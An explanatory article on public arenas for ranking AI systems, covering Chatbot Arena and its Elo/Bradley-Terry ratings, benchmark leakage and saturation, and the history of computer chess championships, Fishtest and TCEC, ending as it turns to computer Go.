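# Open arenas as shared tests of AI progress: computer chess, computer Go and chatbot rankings

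## What an open arena is and how it produces a ranking

An open arena is a public venue where AI systems from many developers compete under the same rules, either repeatedly or continuously, and where anyone can read the results. The systems may play chess or Go against each other, answer the same question side by side, or face people who try to break their safeguards. The organiser combines many individual results into a ranking.

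Chess programs have met in tournaments since 1970. Most arenas still calculate ratings with a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human chess players and that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. In the 2000s, programmers of Go, a board game that computers took longer to master, set up internet servers where their programs could play one another day and night and earn a rating without waiting for the next tournament. Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo's defeat of the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016 were the most famous contests of those decades, but they were not arenas because each matched one machine against one person. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, still count both as forerunners of Kaggle Game Arena, their platform on which language models (the programs behind chatbots) play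 chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced an arena for chatbots, which invited visitors to a website to compare the answers of two models and rated the models as if they were chess players.

### The parts of an arena

Arenas differ in who may enter, who supplies the opponents or tasks, who decides the result, how the results become a ranking, and who can see the data. Chatbot Arena and Kaggle Game Arena differ in nearly all of these.

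Chatbot Arena's public ranking is open to any model that people can download, reach through a paid programming interface or use in a consumer service such as ChatGPT. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rulebook of Arena, the company that now runs the site, also lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. They may test several variants and receive the scores privately. On Kaggle, the organisers chose the leading models from five laboratories as of February 2026 and kept the field small so that every pair could play enough games.

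Visitors to Chatbot Arena type whatever they like. The company picks the two models that answer, and may show new or leading models more often. In chess, each player's moves set the task for the other. Kaggle's organisers have every pair play 40 games, 20 with each colour, to cancel the advantage of moving first.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes a single comparison on Chatbot Arena, known as a battle. The visitor sees two answers marked "Model A" and "Model B", may continue the conversation, and then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad). The names appear only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway it. In chess the rules decide the result, and a model that offers four illegal moves in a row loses the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues see this as the great advantage of games, because human voters, and the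 language models that some tests use as judges, apply uneven standards and tend to favour long answers. That seems right, but a game is also a narrower test, and someone still has to show that a chess result carries over to anything else.

The company Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data. It also gives developers conversations from the tests of their unreleased models to help them improve the models. Arena tells visitors that their conversations may go into public research datasets and private evaluations. Access to conversations can affect the ranking, because a developer who has seen more of what visitors ask can tune a model to it.

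### How an arena differs from a static benchmark

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule. HumanEval, for example, consists of 164 short programming problems, and a model's score is the share that its code solves. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the voting site, sorts tests by two independent features: whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and whether a correct answer or somebody's preference settles the score. Codeforces, an online programming contest, and Chatbot Arena both use fresh questions, but Codeforces scores answers by correctness and Chatbot Arena by preference. Most tests of language models have fixed questions and an answer key, partly because such tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them.

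Fixed test questions can leak into models' training text, and then the score reflects memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available models by giving them a few solved examples and one test question at a time, then letting them keep writing after their answer. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test with the reference solutions, in one case including a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval in this way. Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place among the four to last. This correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those problems unaided, but any leaks that the test missed would still inflate its score.

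A test can also stop separating the best systems when its questions haven't leaked. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the highest level yet reached and chance alone could account for the differences between them. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically shifts such a gap. The gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors on 29 of them. The exact count depends on their decision to calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, which makes it larger. A test of 10,000 questions, for example, counted as having only 100. When they used the full number, most benchmarks moved to a different saturation class, although their order changed little. Keeping the questions secret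 made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to show whether secrecy helps.

An arena partly avoids both problems. Visitors keep bringing new questions, and opponents in a game get stronger as the field improves, so there is no maximum score. However, nobody can run the same test twice. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which covers AI systems that write literature reviews, lists the drawbacks of live arenas: expert voters are expensive, the mix of questions drifts over time, and other researchers have trouble reproducing results offline. It therefore freezes expert comparisons into a fixed dataset, which is as convenient as a static benchmark but will presumably develop the same weaknesses over time.

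### From single results to ratings

When there are only a few players, each can play all the others and the organiser can rank them by counting wins. Counting wins fails when there are hundreds of competitors, many of whom never meet, and when some have faced much stronger opponents than others. Zheng and colleagues wanted a system that could rank all models in a single order even if some pairs had never met, and could place a newcomer after relatively few trials, so they used the Elo rating system.

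An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by d points, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a lead of 400 points. Then 10^(−1) is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A should collect ten points for every one that B collects, which is what odds of 10 to 1 means. For a lead of 50 points, 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75, and E is 1/1.75, or 57%. An expected score of 57% is not quite a 57% chance of winning, because of the draws. A player who wins 57 games in 100 and loses 43 has that score, and so does one who wins 14, draws 86 and loses none.

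After each game the rating moves towards the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the actual score and K is a constant that limits how far one game can move a rating. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual chess values of K as 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players. With K at 16, a player rated 50 points above an opponent gains 6.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. If the 50-point lead is accurate, the player should win about 57 of every 100 games and lose the rest, so the rating barely changes. If the player is stronger than the lead suggests, they will win more often and their rating will rise.

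This update gives recent games more weight than old ones. That makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but the strength of a given version of a language model normally doesn't. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 contests between two models and fed the same results into the Elo formula in different orders. When the models were close in strength, a single ordering could rank the weaker one higher. The ratings became stable only when the researchers averaged them over a hundred or more orderings.

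The remedy is to look at all the results at once. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had used for paired comparisons since 1952, gives each competitor one fixed strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A computer then searches for the set of strengths that makes the whole record of results most probable. The order of the games doesn't affect these estimates. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^a gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(a−b))), which is Elo's curve in different units. One unit of Bradley-Terry strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. Chatbot Arena multiplies its strengths by this factor, so what people call its Elo scores are Bradley-Terry scores on Elo's scale, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking*.

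*Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December progress report by LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, explains that LMSYS made the switch because it had the complete history of votes and most of the models did not change. The exceptions were commercial models that a developer can alter without notice. LMSYS had previously pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Once it separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap close to the 50-point lead worked out above. LMSYS avoided concluding that the model had got worse, since the voters and the opposing models had also changed in between.

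Because the site shows some pairs of models more often than others, Chiang and colleagues give less weight to votes on pairs that are more likely to be drawn. They also calculate a margin of error for each score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own, so models too close to separate can share a place. By 2026, the site no longer gave shared places, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the standard error of a rating as roughly 400 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. That is about 13 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum that the company Arena requires, so a 10-point lead could easily be luck, while a 50-point lead would be clear.

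### Four uses of a ranking

People use arenas to find the better of two systems, to steer research, to inform buyers and the public, and to judge whether a system is safe. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the principle that a benchmark is valid only for a particular conclusion drawn from it. This applies equally to arenas, so the same ratings may be good evidence for one of these purposes and almost worthless for another.

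Finding the better system is the least demanding use of an arena. The arena does it well if the higher-placed system would come out ahead again in fresh contests of the same kind. Only the order has to be right, and the order in a test result seems to hold up better than the scores. *Position* (2025), an essay against giving AI systems tests made for humans, reports that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the ranking of the models held up but their accuracy figures did not. The essay adds that such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, a condition that rival chatbots do not meet. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents, meaning language models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser. A selection of tasks was enough to predict the order of the agents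 under every procedure tried, while predictions of their scores became much worse under the stricter procedures.

Shared tests have long been used to steer research. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces modern benchmarks to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, began to set research groups concrete common problems and used the results to decide on funding. An arena steers research well if the easiest way to rise in its ranking is to build a better system. Developers certainly respond to arenas. The operator of Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, described testing unreleased models under codenames as a way for companies to learn what to release. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that a developer's new flagship model tends to catch up in the categories where the old one trailed. Some of that would happen by chance,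 since a category score that was low through bad luck will usually be higher next time. To estimate how much, the researchers split 116,257 battles into random halves. Even when the catch-up is real, the models may have improved only in their fit to the arena.

A ranking is useful to buyers and the public only if it predicts how a system will do on their own tasks and they understand what the size of a lead means. A model with a 50-point lead, for example, still loses about 43 in 100 comparisons with the lower-ranked model, ties aside. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat arena rankings as a credible sign of quality. The eight computer science researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) were warier. They all distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough way to narrow the choice, and they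 gave more weight to colleagues' advice. Eight people are too few to represent the profession, but their approach fits the guidance for the French government's chatbot arena, whose positions *compar:IA* (2026) describes as indicative and whose purpose it describes as exploratory and educational.

Safety is different because it concerns an absolute level and often a rare event. The safest of ten systems may still be too dangerous to release. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful help in one conversation out of 10,000. Over 1,000 battles, there is about a 90% chance that this never happens, and if it does, the visitor who asked for the help may well vote for the model that gave it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* warns that an average can stay steady while serious failures continue. To measure safety well, an arena would have to define in advance which failures count, have enough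 skilled people try to provoke them, and report how often each system failed as well as which one failed least.

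## Computer chess: championships, rating lists and shared testing

### The first tournaments

In 1970 Tony Marsland, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and wrote chess programs in his spare time, proposed a chess exhibit for the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He had in mind a program playing against people, but Monroe Newborn of Columbia University, one of the conference's organisers, suggested letting programs play one another. Six of them met over three rounds at the New York Hilton from 31 August to 2 September, as Newborn recalled in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess* (2020). Only one of the six computers was in the hotel. Three teams used terminals linked to distant machines, and two relayed their moves by voice over the telephone.

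Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later entered such championships, writes in a history of the event on the chess news site ChessBase that the organisers wanted publicity, support for research, an exchange of ideas and a measure of progress. They got publicity at once. Marsland's program quickly lost its first game because of programming errors, and the *New York Times* ran a headline about a "King-Size Blunder". The event was an incomplete measure of progress because the best-known program, MacHack VI by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, stayed away. It had played in human tournaments since 1967 and held an official rating of about 1520, the level of a club player. Greenblatt later said that games between computers didn't particularly excite him. He also thought it better for the field if programmers could enter a local tournament whenever they were ready, instead of playing four or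 five games once a year.

The ACM tournament became annual, and in 1974 its organisers added a world championship in Stockholm. One organiser, the chess master David Levy, writes in *The World Computer Championships* that they wanted to do for programs what FIDE, the world chess federation, does for people. The Chessprogramming wiki's *World Computer Chess Championship* quotes a programmer of the Soviet program Kaissa who said his team had suggested the championship. Kaissa won the title with a perfect score. Marsland's *A Short History of Computer Chess* (1990) recounts that Kaissa drew an exhibition match with the favourite, the American program Chess 4.0, which had lost to a third program during the tournament. The results did not clearly show that Kaissa was the best program, as often happens when each entrant plays only a few games.

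The organisers got the exchange of ideas they wanted. Programmers talked during the games and over coffee or dinner afterwards, and the ACM conferences held panel discussions on methods. Levy, who commentated on the ACM events from 1971, came to regard these discussions as the main reason programs got stronger from year to year. Judging that claim, and the opposite claim that the tournaments led research astray, requires knowing what the programmers told each other.

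### How a chess program searches

A chess program looks a limited number of half-moves ahead and scores each position it reaches, because there are too many possible sequences of moves to follow to the end of the game. A typical master game lasts 84 half-moves, with about 38 legal moves in each position, which gives more than 10^130 sequences. A simple scoring rule counts material: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, with the opponent's pieces counted as negative.

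The program then works backwards, using a procedure called minimax. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +3 and −2 for White, and the replies to B lead to +1 and 0. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0. White should therefore play B, even though A could lead to the highest score. When the program looks more half-moves ahead, it repeats the same step, taking the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is.

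A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work without changing the answer. If the program has already found that B is worth 0 and then finds a reply to A that leads to −2, it can skip every other reply to A, because A can no longer be the better move. The saving is largest when the program examines good moves first. Iterative deepening, which spread among the teams in the 1970s, helps it do so. The program searches one level deep, then two, then three, and uses each search to put the moves in a better order for the next. Schaeffer quotes Newborn, who estimated that iterative deepening took programs from the level of a good club player almost to that of a master within a year or two.

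The mathematician Claude Shannon described two strategies in 1950. A Type A program examines every move to a certain depth. A Type B program picks out a few promising moves, as people do, and follows only those. Shannon preferred Type B, but the program he described in detail was Type A.

A team could make its chess program stronger by moving it to a faster computer, without a new idea. Ensmenger (2011) makes this point in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, though he writes that the performance of minimax grew in proportion to the computer's speed, which is true of the number of positions examined but not of the search depth. Newborn estimates that each further level takes about four times as long, so a computer 1,000 times faster searches only about five levels deeper, and one twice as fast gains half a level. Progress looked steady because computers kept doubling in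 speed, and each doubling added about the same depth.

### From Chess 3.0 to Deep Blue

Chess 3.0, written by three students at Northwestern University, won in 1970, and its successors won most of the ACM tournaments of that decade. Around the start of the decade, two of the students, David Slate and Larry Atkin, changed the program to examine every move instead of only those it judged promising. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories took this approach further with Belle, which ran on hardware built for chess. Belle tied for first place with a program called Chaos at the 1980 world championship and won the play-off convincingly. Marsland thought this was perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search could more than make up for a lack of chess knowledge, an idea that AI researchers had been slow to accept. The next champion, Cray Blitz, had at first examined only selected moves, but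 its programmers were able to drop the selection once they had a Cray supercomputer.

Hans Berliner, a former world champion in correspondence chess, entered the favourite, a program called J. Biit, in the first tournament in 1970. By the mid-1980s his team at Carnegie Mellon University had built Hitech, one of the two strongest programs of its time. Murray Campbell worked on Hitech and then joined Feng-hsiung Hsu on Deep Thought, also from Carnegie Mellon, which won the 1989 world championship. Hsu and Campbell moved to IBM and developed Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 while examining 200 million positions a second.

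### Did the tournaments help or divert research?

Newborn calls the ACM tournaments "terrific catalysts" and gives them major credit for the victory of 1997. The history from Chess 3.0 to Deep Blue partly supports him, since the same people kept meeting and the successful methods spread. But the main witnesses, Newborn and Levy, also ran the tournaments. Computers would have become faster without these meetings, and programmers also published their methods in books and journals. MacHack already kept a table of positions it had evaluated, one of the important early ideas, and its author did not attend in 1970. To justify giving the tournaments major credit, Newborn would have to show that teams picked up the key ideas sooner because they met. He does not, for example, compare how quickly iterative deepening reached the regular entrants with how quickly it reached programmers who did not attend.

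Ensmenger draws the opposite lesson from much the same history. Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and it improved with every new computer. Tournaments and ratings made this progress visible to anyone, which helped a field that had lost funding in the 1970s after a critical British report. Researchers almost entirely abandoned Type B programs, and with them the original hope of learning how people think. In Ensmenger's view, computer chess produced hardly any theory that was useful elsewhere. He also suggests that the competitive system and its cash prizes contributed to the secrecy around Deep Blue, which IBM took apart soon after the match without explaining its workings to other researchers' satisfaction. If he is right, the habit of sharing that Newborn describes had broken down by the time computer chess had its greatest success.

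John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had made a more specific complaint in *AI as Sport* (1997), a review in *Science* of a book by Newborn. A Russian colleague had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy replied that if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for races, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He listed three abilities that harder problems require and that chess programs did without:

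- selecting promising moves, which early programs did and later ones gave up;
- reasoning by analogy, as in an early Soviet program that set aside a move if a similar move had failed in a parallel position;
- dividing a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analysing them partly separately.

He pointed out that people would play almost as well on a board four times as wide, but programs that treat the whole position at once could no longer search deeply.

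The charge applies less to tournaments in particular than to the decision to aim at playing strength. McCarthy himself says that examining every move made the programs play better, because the early selective ones sometimes discarded good moves. Any fair test of playing strength would have shown this, including the games against people that Greenblatt preferred. The annual tournaments probably helped researchers see it sooner and made it look more conclusive. Some programs stayed selective anyway, including Marsland's Type B program, by then called Awit, which tied for second place at the 1983 world championship. Its other results were mixed, so this is weak evidence about which method was better, but it shows that a selective program could still do well.

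Ensmenger's argument also depends on a path that nobody took. He would need to show that researchers would have worked on more general methods if there had been no tournaments to win, and that those methods would have got somewhere on the computers of the 1970s. His own account contains a reason for doubt. Research on language and on deductive reasoning, which had no comparable series of tournaments, had no comparable successes either. What happened later is mixed evidence. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses a neural network to decide which moves deserve attention, much as Shannon had hoped, and it has been among the best programs in the world since about 2019. So the selective approach did lead somewhere. But Leela's network learned from an enormous number of games against itself, which no laboratory could have afforded in 1975. (Go programmers,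 who could not rely on examining every move, had to look for other methods much earlier.)

McCarthy proposed keeping the tournaments but severely limiting computing power, for example to one second per move on a single design of personal computer. The world championship's organisers took a somewhat similar step in 2010, when they added an event in which all programs ran on equal hardware, but each program still had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds for every move. The test games of the open-source program Stockfish, described below, come closer to his proposal. According to programmers on the TalkChess forum, each side had 15 seconds for the whole game on one processor thread in the first stage of testing. Stockfish's developers have learned to use that time well, and they have brought selection back by having the program cut unpromising lines short. But Stockfish still searches a tree of moves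 and scores the positions at the end. Limited computing time encouraged efficiency, as McCarthy predicted, but did not produce the analogies and partitions he most wanted to see.

### Rybka and the rule on original work

Programmers normally took ideas from rivals, but taking their code was against the rules. Rule 2 of the world championship required each program to be the original work of the people who entered it, and they had to name whoever wrote any game-playing code from which it derived. The organisers could ask to see the source code. *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, describes three programs excluded before Rybka. Its co-authors include Levy, president of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which organised the championship. One of the three was an unauthorised version of a commercial program, in 1989. The programmer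 of another refused an inspection in 2003. The third, in 2006, was built on Fruit, a program by Fabien Letouzey. Its programmers had credited Letouzey in the comments in their code but not on the entry form.

Fruit came second at the 2005 world championship, and Letouzey then published its code under a licence that lets others reuse it if they publish their own. That December, Vasik Rajlich released a version of Rybka that was hundreds of rating points stronger than his earlier ones. Rybka won four world championships in a row, from 2007 to 2010. In March 2011, fourteen programmers, including Letouzey, complained to the ICGA that Rybka was derived from Fruit.

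Levy (2011), in *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships*, announced in June 2011 that the ICGA's executive had found, by five votes to none, that Rajlich had plagiarised Fruit and a second program, Crafty. The executive annulled his results from 2006 to 2010, demanded the trophies and prize money back and banned him for life. Rajlich denied the charge. In an email that ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)* quotes in his defence, he wrote that Rybka's code was original and that he had often acknowledged taking ideas from Fruit. He and a fellow complainant took the ICGA to FIDE's ethics commission (case 2/2012). In the part of its ruling that the complainants made public in 2015, the commission faulted the lifetime ban because it lacked a clear basis in the ICGA's statutes and Rajlich had not had sufficient procedural guarantees.

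Everyone used minimax and alpha-beta, and nobody owed anyone credit for them. But the dispute was partly about whether a programmer who reads a rival's published code and writes the same scoring rules in different words has taken an idea or made a copy, and inspecting the code can't settle that. It was also unclear who should judge. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, sat on the three-person secretariat that wrote the investigation's report. Several of the fourteen complainants, including those behind Zappa and Shredder, had written programs that inherited Rybka's titles. These interests don't make the finding wrong, and probably few people outside the competition could read such code, but they meant that the arena had no disinterested judge for its most serious case. By 2013 the ICGA had relaxed the rule to let entrants use other people's code if they had a legal right to it and declared it.

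### The last world championship

The last world championship took place in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024. The ICGA said in the announcement that it was ending the event because people can no longer beat the top programs, making them stronger has no real research value, and most games between them end in a draw. The results support the point about draws. Nine programs played each other once, and although the two weakest lost nearly all their games, the other seven drew 18 of the 21 games they played among themselves. Stoofvlees, Jonny and Raptor tied for first place. They finished half a point ahead of the next program because each had won one of those 21 games.

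Eight games per program could hardly have shown which was strongest in any case. If half the games are drawn, the standard error of a score over eight games is about 12 percentage points, or close to 90 Elo points. The leading programs are much too close in strength for such an event to rank them reliably. The same was true in 1974, but no better evidence was available then.

The best programs had stopped entering the championship well before it lost its purpose. In 2009 Levy announced at short notice that entrants could use no more than eight processor cores, which led to long arguments and then to the separate event on equal hardware. In 2017 the ICGA waived the entry fee, cut the field to four and offered each contestant 1,000 euros towards expenses, saying it wanted to attract the strongest programs. Neither Stockfish nor Leela Chess Zero competed in 2024. The closest entrant was ShashChess,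 which derives from Stockfish, and the ICGA noted in its list of participants that the Stockfish team did not endorse the entry. *The 2025 Computer Olympiad* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) reports that the ICGA's competitions for other games have continued.

### Rating lists and an online championship

Chess programmers had meanwhile moved closer to what Greenblatt wanted in 1970, a place where a program can play whenever it is ready. Rating lists were the first step. Members of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) have tested commercial chess computers and programs against one another since the 1980s, and tied their rating scale to games against Swedish tournament players. Since the mid-2000s, volunteers for the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) have tested many more engines, as chess programs are now usually called, including free ones.

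Unlike in a championship, the testers who compile these lists obtain a copy of the program and play the games themselves, so its author doesn't have to travel, pay a fee or even agree. A developer therefore cannot protect a reputation by staying away, unless the program is private, as Deep Blue was. The testers can also play hundreds or thousands of games on similar hardware. However, the ratings measure strength only relative to the other engines in the pool. The Wikipedia article *Stockfish (chess)* gives Stockfish a CCRL rating of 3653 in June 2026, at 15 minutes for 40 moves. ICGA's *World Computer Chess Championship* (2024), a set of posters for the final event, jokingly lists Magnus Carlsen as a "non-participant" with a FIDE rating of 2831. Hardly any recent games connect the two scales, so the gap of about 800 points is only a rough indication of the difference in strength.

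The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which runs online, took over as the title event. The engines play on the organisers' computers through a series of leagues, and the best two meet in a 100-game final. Spectators follow every game live. In Season 21 each engine had two hours per game plus ten seconds a move, according to Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*. In the final of Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026, Stockfish beat the newcomer Reckless by 59 to 41. It was Stockfish's nineteenth title and twelfth in a row, according to Chessdom's *stockfish claims its 19th tcec title defeating reckless in the superfinal*.

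### Fishtest: an arena for changes to one program

Much of Stockfish's lead comes from its own public testing site, Fishtest. Anyone can propose a change to the engine's code. Volunteers' computers, running a small program called a worker, then play games between the current version and the changed one. Fishtest is not fully an open arena, because all the contestants are versions of the same engine, but it has the most rigorous method in computer chess for deciding when a result is good enough.

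Most useful changes to a chess engine are tiny. A gain of two Elo points means an expected score of 50.3%, and it takes an enormous number of games to tell that from 50%. Fixing the number of games in advance would waste most of them on changes that are obviously bad, while stopping whenever the score looked good would let through many changes that had just been lucky. The sequential probability ratio test lets testers check the results after every game while keeping error rates within limits they chose beforehand.

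The testers begin with two hypotheses. For the fast first stage, the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the values 0 and 2: either the change is worth nothing or it is worth two Elo points. They also choose two error rates, α for accepting a worthless change and β for rejecting a good one, and set both at 5%. As the games come in, the system calculates

LLR = ln [ P(results, if the change is worth 2 points) / P(results, if it is worth 0) ]

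This log-likelihood ratio starts at zero. Wins push it up and losses push it down. The test stops when it reaches one of two bounds, whose formulas appear in the code that a forum user posted under the title *The SPRT without draw model*:

upper bound = ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

lower bound = ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.05/0.95) = −ln 19 ≈ −2.94

Any sequence of game results that reaches the upper bound is at least 19 times as probable for a good change as for a worthless one. A good change reaches that bound about 95% of the time, so a worthless change reaches it no more than about 5% of the time (95% divided by 19). By the same reasoning, a good change reaches the lower bound no more than about 5% of the time.

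The ratio moves slowly. Ignoring draws, a change worth two points has a 50.29% chance of winning a game, and a change worth nothing has a 50% chance. A win therefore adds ln(0.5029/0.5), or about 0.0057, and a loss subtracts almost exactly as much. A change worth two points reaches the upper bound in about 160,000 games on average, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 330,000. The saving is greatest for bad changes. One that weakens the engine by five points reaches the lower bound after about 30,000 games. In practice Fishtest needs fewer games, because it also uses draws and the pairing of games.

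Changes whose true effect lies between the two hypotheses are the hardest to decide. In the forum thread *SPRT questions*, Uri Blass asked about a change that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with 38,339 wins, 37,483 losses, 157,885 draws and a ratio of 0.72. These results imply a gain of about 1.3 Elo points. The upper hypothesis, which the testers had stated on a different scale, was equivalent to about 2.4 points at that rate of draws. The change therefore lay almost exactly halfway between the hypotheses, where each new game is about as likely to move the ratio one way as the other. Such a long test is reasonable, since it matters little whether the developers accept the change, but it occupies computers that could be testing something else.

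A change that passes the first stage goes on to a second with more time per game. The thread *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site* describes the stages at a time when each side had 15 seconds in the first and 60 in the second. The wiki gives stricter hypotheses for the longer games, 0.5 and 2.5 points. A worthless change has at most a one in 400 chance of passing both stages, so about five out of 2,000 such changes could get through. The second stage also catches changes that help only in very fast games. When programmers remove code to simplify the engine, they use the hypotheses −1.75 and 0.25 to check that the removal does no real harm.

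Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains two further precautions. Fishtest has the two versions play each opening twice, once with each colour, and counts the combined result of the pair, which can be 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. If an opening favours White so much that each version wins with White, the pair counts as level, because the two wins don't show which version is better. Fishtest also looks for volunteers' computers whose results differ too much from everyone else's, because a faulty computer or dishonest volunteer would otherwise add false games to every test they took part in.

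Stockfish's shared testing guides research about as directly as an arena can, because a programmer learns within days whether an idea makes the engine stronger. The surest way to get a change accepted is to propose a good one. The weakness is that Stockfish plays against itself. According to Stockfish's own announcement, version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points in games against version 18. Versions of one engine share many tendencies and weaknesses, so the gain may be larger or smaller against other engines. TCEC and the rating lists include games against those engines.

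### Why strong engines draw, and what imposed openings change

Chess has a ceiling as a test of engines, even though the opponents keep improving. Most experts believe that the game is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so an engine can win from the starting position only if its opponent makes one. If one engine makes a losing mistake in 1% of its games and another in 2%, the first wins about 2 games in 100 against the second, loses 1 and draws 97. It is twice as reliable, but it scores only 50.5%, a lead of three or four Elo points. Halving both error rates also halves the lead. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, top engines of similar strength draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, especially with plenty of time and powerful hardware. This is the kind of saturation that Akhtar and colleagues found in static benchmarks, but in chess it occurred without any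 leaked test questions.

Organisers get around it by choosing the opening moves themselves. They start the engines from a position in which one side has a clear advantage, close to the border between a draw and a win, where a small inaccuracy can decide the game. The engines then swap colours and play the same position again. Suppose the stronger engine wins 60% of its games with the better side, the weaker engine wins 50%, and all the other games are draws. The stronger engine then scores 52.5% overall, a lead of about 17 Elo points.

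Stockfish's winning finals in TCEC, which Chessdom lists, show the effect. Each of the matches below had 100 games.

| Season | Runner-up | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 19 (2020) | Leela Chess Zero | 18 | 73 | 9 |
| 22 (2022) | KomodoDragon | 28 | 63 | 9 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 |
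| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

The number of draws fell from 81 to 36 while the engines were getting stronger, whereas from balanced positions it would have risen. Stockfish's defeats rose from 9 to 23 because its opponents received the better side of a lopsided opening in half the games. Choosing the openings takes some skill, because too much bias is as useless as too little. According to a report on Season 23 on the African Chess Confederation's site, the final began with a "busted" opening, meaning one that both engines win when they have the advantage.

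A rating difference therefore means different things under different openings. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which it calls convincing and which amounts to a lead of 60 Elo points. Stockfish's victory over Reckless, with 41 wins and 23 losses, amounts to 63. But if the games are treated as independent, the first result is about four standard errors from an even score and the second a little over two. This somewhat overstates the doubt about the second result, because the openings came in pairs. Fishtest states its hypotheses in normalized Elo, which accounts for how much results vary from game to game, so the length of a test no longer depends on the openings or the share of draws.

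Imposed openings change what the games test, and no formula can correct for that. The engines have to win a good position or save a bad one, but they never have to reach either on their own. The Season 19 final was level after 51 games. Stockfish pulled away only as the openings became more unbalanced, because it won more of its superior positions than Leela did, according to TCEC's report. With different openings, the two engines might have finished much closer together. Fishtest has also switched to unbalanced openings, and its developers are mostly satisfied with them. But one of the maintainers, quoted in the forum thread *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening*, mentioned a case where the measured gain differed considerably between the old openings and the new ones.

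## Computer Go: play servers and bot tournaments

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the best Go programs still lost to strong amateurs who gave them an enormous head start. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19, though programmers often used a 9×9 board. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. The difference in rank between two players is roughly the number of extra stones (handicap stones) the weaker one needs at the start for an even game.

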